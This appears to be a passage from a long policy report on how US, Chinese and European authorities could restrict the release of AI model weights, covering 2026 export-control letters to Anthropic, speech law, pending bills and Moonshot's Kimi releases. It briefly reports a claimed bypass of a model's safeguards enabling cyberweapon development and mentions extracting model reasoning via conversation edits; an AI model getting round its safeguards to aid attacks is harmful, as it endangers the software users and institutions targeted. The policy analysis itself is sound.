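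Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. This included its own foreign employees in the United States, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

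Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

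Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restriction, and accounts differ. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to either fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials were worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with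 the company.

Anthropic was in effect arguing that Fable's marginal risk was small. Hoefer contrasts this with a capability test, under which a dangerous ability justifies control even if comparable models are already available. He points out that the government has not published a standard linking test results to restrictions, so outsiders can't tell which test officials applied.

Four House members, two from each party, pressed Lutnick on this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether any unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. If any did, Commerce had restricted models whose developer could monitor users and block accounts, while leaving alone models whose developers could do neither.

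The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 after Commerce evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the rest of the order on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

One of Anthropic's customers had sued by then. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who could no longer use Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and broken both the emergency-powers law and the law on administrative procedure, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case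 after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

The government can still use "is informed" letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary review. The reported exemption for open-weight models means that their American developers may have no review to follow but could still receive a letter.

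### Would the same letter stop a publication?

Export controls are hard to apply to hosted access because the weights stay on the developer's servers while users send prompts and get answers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

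Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is unconvinced by the government's possible reply that foreign companies can copy a hosted model by training their own on its answers. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model, which is also laborious, should count for more.

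Weights raise fewer of these difficulties, because anyone who downloads them has the model itself. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. BIS could also defend a worldwide licence requirement more easily for weights than for a hosted service, since a developer that posts files for anyone to download can't keep them from Chinese military intelligence. No licence condition could prevent that access, so requiring a licence would in practice mean banning publication.

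The main obstacle is section 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes unclassified technology or software from the regulations once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). BIS can send an "is informed" letter only about items that are subject to the regulations, so it cannot use one to restrict weights that are already freely available online.

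Weights that exist only on a company's own servers are unpublished, so BIS could require a licence to send them to a data centre in France or give them to a foreign engineer in California. It is less clear whether BIS could require a licence for the upload that makes them public.

On a literal reading, the weights are still unpublished when the developer uploads them, so making them available abroad is an export of controlled technology that requires a licence. The word "has" supports this reading, because an exemption for material that has become public need not cover the act of making it public.

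Older BIS guidance supports the opposite reading. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) included an official question and answer about whether a researcher needed a licence to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign journal. The answer, as reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, was no, because the rules did not cover "technology that is made public by the transaction in question". A developer could make the same argument about uploading model weights. BIS revised section 734.7 in 2016, so the guidance may no longer have any force, but officials would have to explain to a judge why they had abandoned it.

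The exceptions to section 734.7 also support the developer's case. Since 2020, certain files for making guns with computer-controlled machine tools or 3D printers have stayed under the rules even when posted online. Another exception, which dates from the disputes of the 1990s, covers some encryption software. BIS had to write these exceptions to keep control of files posted online, which suggests that the ordinary rule leaves people free to publish, and it has written no such exception for AI weights.

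Some developers have a further defence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) exempts results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, even before publication. The exemption mainly protects research whose results people ordinarily share and that nobody has agreed to keep secret. A university laboratory could probably rely on it, but a company that has been selling access to a model while keeping the weights secret would have more trouble. Such a company might therefore be easier to stop than one that publishes immediately.

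The licence may also affect whether BIS can control the weights after release. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some businesses to make a separate agreement, and a licence that limits redistribution might count as a restriction on further dissemination. If so, the weights would not be legally "published", and BIS could still control them. A developer could avoid this by choosing a more permissive licence, although that would make the model even easier to spread.

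A letter has a reasonable but uncertain legal basis if sent before the upload and almost none if sent afterwards. An uncertain basis may still be enough to delay a release for a few weeks. Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2021), a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. A company with American staff and investors would probably hold back the weights and contest the letter later, much as Anthropic complied with an order it publicly disputed. But BIS has to know about the release beforehand. It had time to write to Anthropic after the launch because Anthropic could still withdraw its models, which it could not have done if it had put the weights on BitTorrent.

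### Other powers the government could use

The main alternative to the military-intelligence rule is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It replaced most of the older Export Administration Act, which NTIA had mentioned. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the 2018 Act has no expiry date. Section 4817 allows interim controls, but only on technology that the government has identified as emerging or foundational. Before a technology is identified, several agencies have to consider how far other countries have developed it, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The public also has a chance to comment.

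BIS could argue that controls called "interim" would be useless if officials had to finish this process first. The four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the process and, if not, on what authority. Foreign development would be a particular problem for a restriction on open weights. If a Chinese model with similar abilities is already public, it is hard to argue that blocking an American one would stop the technology from spreading.

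Section 4817 is also weak for this purpose because it doesn't let BIS control material that the emergency-powers law exempts, including "informational materials". Lutnick relied on this section in June, so a court might have had to decide whether an AI model is informational material.

BIS could instead add weights to its list of controlled items. It did so in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the entry had a broad exclusion for models whose weights were public. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

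Reviving 4E091 unchanged would not restrict open weights. BIS would have to drop the exclusion for them and add weights to the exceptions in section 734.7, as it did with gun files. It would also need a better threshold, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ operations, according to figures its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that December.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act faster by using 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent listing. BIS used this category in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images, and the control took effect on the day BIS published it. A 0Y521 entry for weights would apply to every developer, and developers would know in advance which models it covered. BIS would still have to deal with section 734.7, and the State and Defense departments would have to agree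 to the listing.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president broader powers. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used this law to ban the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But Congress added an exception for informational materials in any format, such as books, films and recordings. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on this exception to block President Trump's ban on new downloads of the video app TikTok.

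No court has decided whether the exception covers weights. A developer would argue that weights are information in digital form. The government would argue that they are closer to a machine that produces information, and that Congress left room to control exports that contribute to weapons proliferation. The proliferation argument would be more persuasive for a model that helps people make biological weapons than for one that is good at hacking. Harvard Law Review considers emergency powers an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls. It adds that the existing emergency over communications technology was designed for imports, and that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

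The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping a release because it does not clearly let officials forbid a company to give something away. The government could use it to put its own orders ahead of other customers' or to direct how companies allocate scarce goods and services, but weights are not scarce, since copying them costs almost nothing. The government used the Act in 2024 to demand information about AI models, and officials could still use it to find out about a planned release in time to use another power.

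### Are weights speech?

Even a clearly worded export rule would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, and software can qualify as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein won a ruling that the source code of his encryption program was speech (Rozenshtein, Lawfare, 2024). The district court held that requiring a licence to export his paper about the program was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens.

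Programmers write source code and read each other's, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law limiting the transmission of weights targets what they do, since they generally express nothing. Courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions that target function, even on source code. If weights had any First Amendment protection on this view, a judge would probably ask whether the restriction served an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary.

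Another article on Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to use the least restrictive way to achieve its aim. Few laws survive that test. A ban on all weights above a certain size almost certainly wouldn't, because it would cover many harmless models.

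The argument that the government can restrict weights because of what they do is more convincing for weights alone. It is weaker when researchers publish weights so that others can check a scientific claim, or when officials dislike the opinions a model produces. A restriction is therefore more likely to survive in court if it is based on a measured ability, such as building working attacks on software, and leaves developers free to publish papers about how they trained the model.

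Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order blocking publication in advance, is unconstitutional, but they sometimes allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The cases suggest that officials would need specific evidence of grave harm to stop a release, and that they could lose their argument during the lawsuit if a foreign developer released a comparable open-weight model.

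Recent cases have given officials and developers little guidance on what judges would allow. Legion dropped its suit before any ruling, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) ordered the dismissal of a law firm's challenge to the State Department office that licenses arms exports.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for model weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the safeguards would burden the government fairly little, while losing in court could leave it with no working power during an emergency.

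The usual safeguards for licensing speech come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The licensing body must decide quickly, and its restraint can last only a short time before a court reviews it. The government, not the speaker, must go to court and prove its case. Judges in related cases have also required clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

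A law could let the government postpone publication for 30 days if a model exceeded a published capability threshold. To extend the delay, officials would have to persuade a judge, who could look at secret test results in private. If they missed the deadline, the developer could publish. Such a law would give testers time and would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than an open-ended ban, but 30 days may be too short for biology tests.

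The June letter had almost none of these protections. It applied "until further notice", gave no reason and set no deadline for a decision. The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on rulemaking and court review, which would have made part of Legion's case difficult. A developer could still bring a constitutional challenge or argue that BIS had gone beyond what the Act allows.

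### What the proposals in Congress would add

Congress could replace these improvised powers with an explicit one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026.

The proposals differ mostly in how early the government would get involved. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains a blocking power but no binding federal safety standards. Developers could publish unless officials intervened, so stopping a dangerous open-weight release would depend on how quickly the regulator noticed and acted.

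Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If "release" includes publishing weights, they would stay private during a slow review, whereas now a developer can publish them while the government is still deciding. The proposal is therefore the best suited of the three to preventing irreversible harm. It is also the most vulnerable to a prior-restraint challenge, because every covered developer would need permission, even for a harmless model. Deadlines and prompt access to a judge would reduce that vulnerability.

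The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn about a dangerous capability, or a plan to publish, months before outsiders. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This might deter more open-weight releases than a ban would, because developers can't supervise the copies that other people run. However, courts might have to decide whether a heavily modified copy still counts as the developer's model. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months in AISI's 2026 study, so they could match the hacking ability of today's best closed models in less than half that time.

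All three, like a notification duty, would need to treat publishing weights as a separate event, so that approval of a hosted model did not also cover publishing its weights.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, to deal with models that escape their guardrails or have insufficient ones, according to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The events of June showed that a shutdown power is useful for a hosted model. But it can't stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, so for open weights Congress would have to give officials a power they can use before publication.

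### The powers compared

Apart from the June letter and the SAFE AI Act's 18 months, the speeds below are estimates.

| Power | Speed | Reach over open weights | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter citing military-intelligence risk | Hours | An American developer's unpublished weights; nothing once they are freely available | The exclusion for published material may cover the upload itself |
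| Interim control under the 2018 Act | Hours if BIS skips the identification process; otherwise months | Same | Required process; exception for informational materials |
| New control-list entry, with a change to section 734.7 | Weeks; possibly less through the holding category | A defined class of weights from any American developer | Prior restraint, especially if the class is broad |
| Emergency economic powers | Days after the president declares an emergency | Transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Exception for informational materials |
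| Defense Production Act | Weeks | Information about a planned release | No clear power to forbid publication |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Power to block dangerous models | Prior restraint; depends on officials acting in time |
| MONITOR Act | Not law; would apply before each release | Approval before release, if publishing weights counts as one | Prior restraint, because it covers harmless models too |
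| SAFE AI Act | Not law; most measures would start after 18 months | Evaluators inside companies, liability and a power to block | Prior restraint; unclear liability for modified copies |

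## Models released from abroad

The United States can stop a release only if its officials can reach the developer, but in December 2026 the best open-weight models came from China. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. If the United States had barred its own companies from publishing weights, people could still have downloaded Kimi. China's government is best placed to keep such a model private.

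The case of Manus, an AI-agent company, suggests that the Chinese government could stop a company in China from releasing a model's weights. 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, reports that Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese officials ordered the companies to undo the sale, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Manus had already left China, so the government presumably has at least as much power over a company based in Beijing.

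### What Beijing has proposed

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), another Washington think tank, adds that the proposals covered both closed and open models, with simple licences for weaker ones and closer control of stronger ones. The talks did not lead to an immediate ban, and Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

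Chinese scholars had already proposed similar systems. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would only have to register basic models, but frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would normally not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar the publication of weights that could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in software. Huang's proposal is closer to NTIA's portfolio of risk cases because it starts from particular harms.

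On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published draft export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 new entries concern AI. China would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws. According to 南风窗, it would also restrict exports of the core technology of any large model that uses at least 10²⁶ computing operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

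The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 南风窗 applies these rules to four models:

| Model | Criterion it meets | Weights public? | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes, for the open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Global top ten (it has 1.6 trillion parameters) | Yes | Exempt |
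| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |

The exemption does not clearly cover new models, because weights still on a developer's servers are not "already" public. The first upload might therefore need a licence, and American export rules have the same ambiguity. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that new releases would still need some form of approval, which officials could refuse.

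Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration smoothly.

The three criteria for large models are poor measures of danger. Developers can train very capable models with under 10²⁶ operations, and a model can drop out of the top ten and still be just as useful to an attacker. The entries on malware and software flaws relate more directly to actual harms, but it is unclear whether they cover a general-purpose model like GLM-5.3, which can build attacks although nobody sells it for that purpose.

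### Is China closing its models?

Analysts disagree about what the draft means. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described "a potential shift in" China's "longtime embrace of open-weight models". Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, had already predicted that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the column describes present policy and the other two mostly concern what might come next.

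China has strong reasons to keep its models open. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that the country had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models, lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them, and lets Chinese banks, ministries and military units run them offline on secret data. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the political advantages are too great for the Communist Party to give up, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

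In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the Chinese government has not settled how to balance openness against security. He suggests that Chinese officials may feel able to wait because American labs are about six months ahead and will probably encounter new dangers first. If so, China is informally doing what NTIA recommended, using American closed models to preview the risks. If an open-weight developer encountered those dangers first, China would get no more warning than the United States.

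Webster expects Chinese officials to step in only when security risks they cannot reduce outweigh the benefits to China. A cyber disaster blamed on a Chinese model might persuade them, because it could damage the country's reputation. But other governments can't assume that China's threshold would match theirs, since a model that mostly endangered American hospitals might seem much less urgent to Chinese officials.

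Companies might also close their models without being ordered to. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, written before DeepSeek V4 came out, doubted that the state would spend the billions needed to subsidise open models. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, which Webster thinks was probably for commercial reasons. It returned to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, and now seeks a share of the revenue that other companies earn from hosting them. If such deals bring in enough money, developers will have less reason to keep their weights private.

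The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence on current policy. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared, even though its roughly 3 trillion parameters exceed the proposed limit. China was evidently not closing its best models that autumn, though the final list could still change this.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot tested the model on its own benchmark, which involves finding and exploiting software flaws. The model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%.

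Comparing two versions of the same model is a sound way to measure the effect, which was a modest drop of about a tenth in the success rate. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so the public got a better hacking model than Moonshot had released before. The benchmark may hide a larger difference on harder attacks, because both versions could do most of the tasks. It may also overstate the protection, since it doesn't show how well the model would do after someone fine-tuned it on the missing material. Hacking skill is hard to remove this way because so much of it is ordinary programming.

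According to AsiaOne, Moonshot said it does not want its published weights to advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. If that frontier includes closed models, this standard is much weaker than NTIA's. A developer could meet it and still publish weights that matched the best closed model, giving attackers a capability that no open-weight model had offered.

The draft export controls can't explain the decision, because Moonshot had to filter the data before it trained the model, and the draft came out only eight days before the announcement. The July talks might have influenced the decision, but reports of the talks did not name Moonshot.

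### What other governments can do

American officials have mostly considered penalties for the developers. The Entity List, kept by BIS, covers foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology subject to export rules. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of copying American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that listings and sanctions were "on the table", according to Uren. By mid-October the government had not listed any open-weight developer over such copying, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

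A listing would make it harder for a developer to buy American chips, which could delay its next model. It would not affect weights already online, which Americans could still download because the list restricts only what people send to a company.

Treasury sanctions can go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a company. Their effect on a published model would depend partly on its licence. Moonshot requires some businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, which an American cloud company could not lawfully do if Moonshot were under full sanctions. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, so an American company can host it without dealing with DeepSeek. The emergency-powers law also has an exception for informational materials that might protect downloads.

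Procurement bans are easier to impose. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to IANS's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The department issued the order in late July and made its notice public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Such a ban can protect government systems from hidden backdoors and keep official data away from a foreign company, but it doesn't affect private users, including criminals.

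The government has more influence over the computing power that developers need for their next models than over weights they have already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In November, the Commerce Department introduced new limits on some advanced computing outside China, where Chinese companies had been using chips they could not import. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may slip to 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation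 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Such a delay would give other governments much more time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at release. If no better open-weight model appeared for six months, the lag would grow to about eight months, and if none appeared for a year, to about fourteen. But another developer could release a better model sooner, and chip limits slow harmless models along with dangerous ones. Chip limits may also give Chinese companies another reason to publish the models they finish. A developer with few chips struggles to serve many customers itself, so it benefits from letting others run its model.

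American labs are also trying to slow Chinese developers by making their own models harder to copy. Zhou describes a change by Anthropic that stops users from editing a conversation's history. Such edits can help users extract a model's reasoning. Measures like this may have a limited effect on the best Chinese models. Uren cites two observers, one of them at OpenAI, who doubt that copying explains much of those models' recent progress.

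### Platforms, cloud providers and enforcement

Governments could also put duties on the companies that distribute or run the weights. Lawfare reports that people in the United States have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that more than 230 companies and organisations have opposed broad restrictions. Microsoft (2026), which sells cloud services that people use to run open-weight models, published an industry letter in August arguing that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

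A platform such as Hugging Face can delete a banned model's page and recognise exact copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and users modify models constantly. Cheung and Wang report that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on the site. Because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, the platform could find many derivatives by comparing the weights directly. This would be harder for a cloud provider, which would have to inspect files on machines that its customers rent privately.

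Opponents of a ban argue that it would come too late. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate American users. Peng's timing is roughly right for anyone with a fast connection. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, a common level of compression. Downloading them takes about three hours at one gigabit per second, or under 20 minutes at ten. If a government ordered a takedown the next morning, many copies would already exist.

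MacCarthy replies that outlawed weights might not be easy to get, because a ban can reach hosting platforms and cloud companies. Large models also need hardware that few people own, so most people who had the files would still have to rent the hardware to run them. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes ten of them just to hold Kimi K3 at that compression. An engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little for China's security because most people lack the computing power to threaten it, though Z.ai has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

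The hardware argument holds for amateurs but is much weaker for organised criminals, who could buy two servers or rent them from a company in a country that ignores the ban. They may not need their own servers, since AISI ran GLM-5.2's simulated attacks through outside providers. The protection also fades within about a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, as models small enough to run on a gaming computer catch up. A ban on hosting could therefore keep a dangerous model from many casual users for some months, but would also keep the model from defenders who obey the law.

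Stopping the upload would be far more effective, but for Chinese models that requires the Chinese government's help. When China's commerce ministry condemned the federal ban in October, it also urged the US government to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The two governments could share test results through that dialogue. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights, which would have been enough time to warn Chinese officials if the tests had found something alarming. Those officials would have had to decide whether the warning was sincere or an attempt to protect American companies from a cheaper rival.

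## Response time against the speed of release

The four days between the assessment of Kimi K3 and the upload of its weights were long enough to send a warning. Stopping a release takes longer, because officials have to decide that the danger justifies an order and then deliver it to a company that will obey.

### The condition for success

A government can stop a release only if

D + E + J + F < W

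W is the warning time, in days, between the first sign of a release and the weights becoming public. D is the time officials take to detect that sign, E the time to evaluate the model, J the time to reach a judgement, and F the time enforcement takes, ending when the developer has to comply.

When a developer announces a release date, the government learns of the planned release with almost no delay. When a developer publishes without warning, as Mistral did with Mixtral 8x7B, the government has no time to act before the release, and no response is fast enough.

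E was seven days for the partial cyber tests of Kimi K3, but it can be much longer. AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, though officials may have known them earlier. Laboratory checks on biology take weeks.

J is the hardest to document, because governments rarely disclose when they started deliberating. One rough guide is the 18 days between the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 and the end of the restriction. It took officials that long to settle a dispute over two models with an American company that wanted its products back on sale.

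F was a matter of hours in that case, because Commerce already had a power it could use. If officials first have to write a rule, F can be a year.

Adding the four times together assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. Lawyers can draft an order while testers are still working, which shortens the total. But the steps also overrun. A government whose response takes eleven days on average will miss an eleven-day deadline about half the time, so its average needs to be shorter than the deadline.

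### Eleven days in July

The timeline of Kimi K3's release shows how little time governments have to respond. 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the model was uploaded on 27 July at 11 p.m. in Beijing, 11 a.m. in Washington.

| Date | Event | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 July | Moonshot offers Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promises the weights by 27 July | 11 |
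| Monday 20 July | Axios reports that US officials are again discussing limits on Chinese models | 7 |
| Thursday 23 July | AISI and CAISI publish their assessment | 4 |
| Monday 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights | 0 |

With D at zero and E at seven days, officials in Washington had less than four days for judgement and enforcement together. Two of those days were a weekend, so they had only Friday and part of Monday morning.

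US officials had no way to stop the upload itself, since neither a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor an Entity List entry would have prevented a Chinese company from giving files away. BIS could have written to Hugging Face, where Moonshot planned to publish the model, but the legal basis would have been weak and Moonshot could have switched to a Chinese platform such as ModelScope. The White House's voluntary review can last up to 30 days, nearly three times as long as the time available, and Moonshot did not submit the model for it, as thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3*.

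The measures discussed that week were aimed at American users. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), which relays the Axios report, lists ideas from the year before: Entity List entries for Chinese labs, official security warnings, and an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' safety and accepted liability for incidents. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department had also circulated a draft rule on Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The government had adopted none of these. Uko (2026) added in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

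European officials could do even less. The Commission could not restrict a general-purpose model until 2 August, six days after the upload. AISI can test a model and publish the results, but it cannot block a release. The Chinese government was the only one that could have stopped this release.

Every government could still have asked Moonshot to wait, or told hospitals and utilities to speed up their security updates. The assessment gave them little reason to do more in July, since Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models. But governments would have faced the same obstacles if a far more dangerous model had been released on the same timetable.

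Moonshot released the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, again eleven days after announcing it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they went up on Hugging Face. The Commission had its powers by then, but the ten working days that EU procedure normally gives a company to respond would have run until Friday 6 November, two days after the upload.

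If Moonshot had been based in California, BIS could have sent it a letter on Friday 24 July, the eighth day, and the letter would probably have delayed the upload.

### How long each instrument takes

A letter to one company takes effect the same day, as Anthropic found in June.

An interim rule, which BIS can issue without first asking for comments, can also take effect quickly once it is written. The export controls on advanced chips that BIS released on 7 October 2022 took effect in stages over the following two weeks. The January 2025 rule on the weights of closed models gave companies about four months before most of its requirements applied. Neither period includes the drafting, which is not public and probably takes months for a technical rule.

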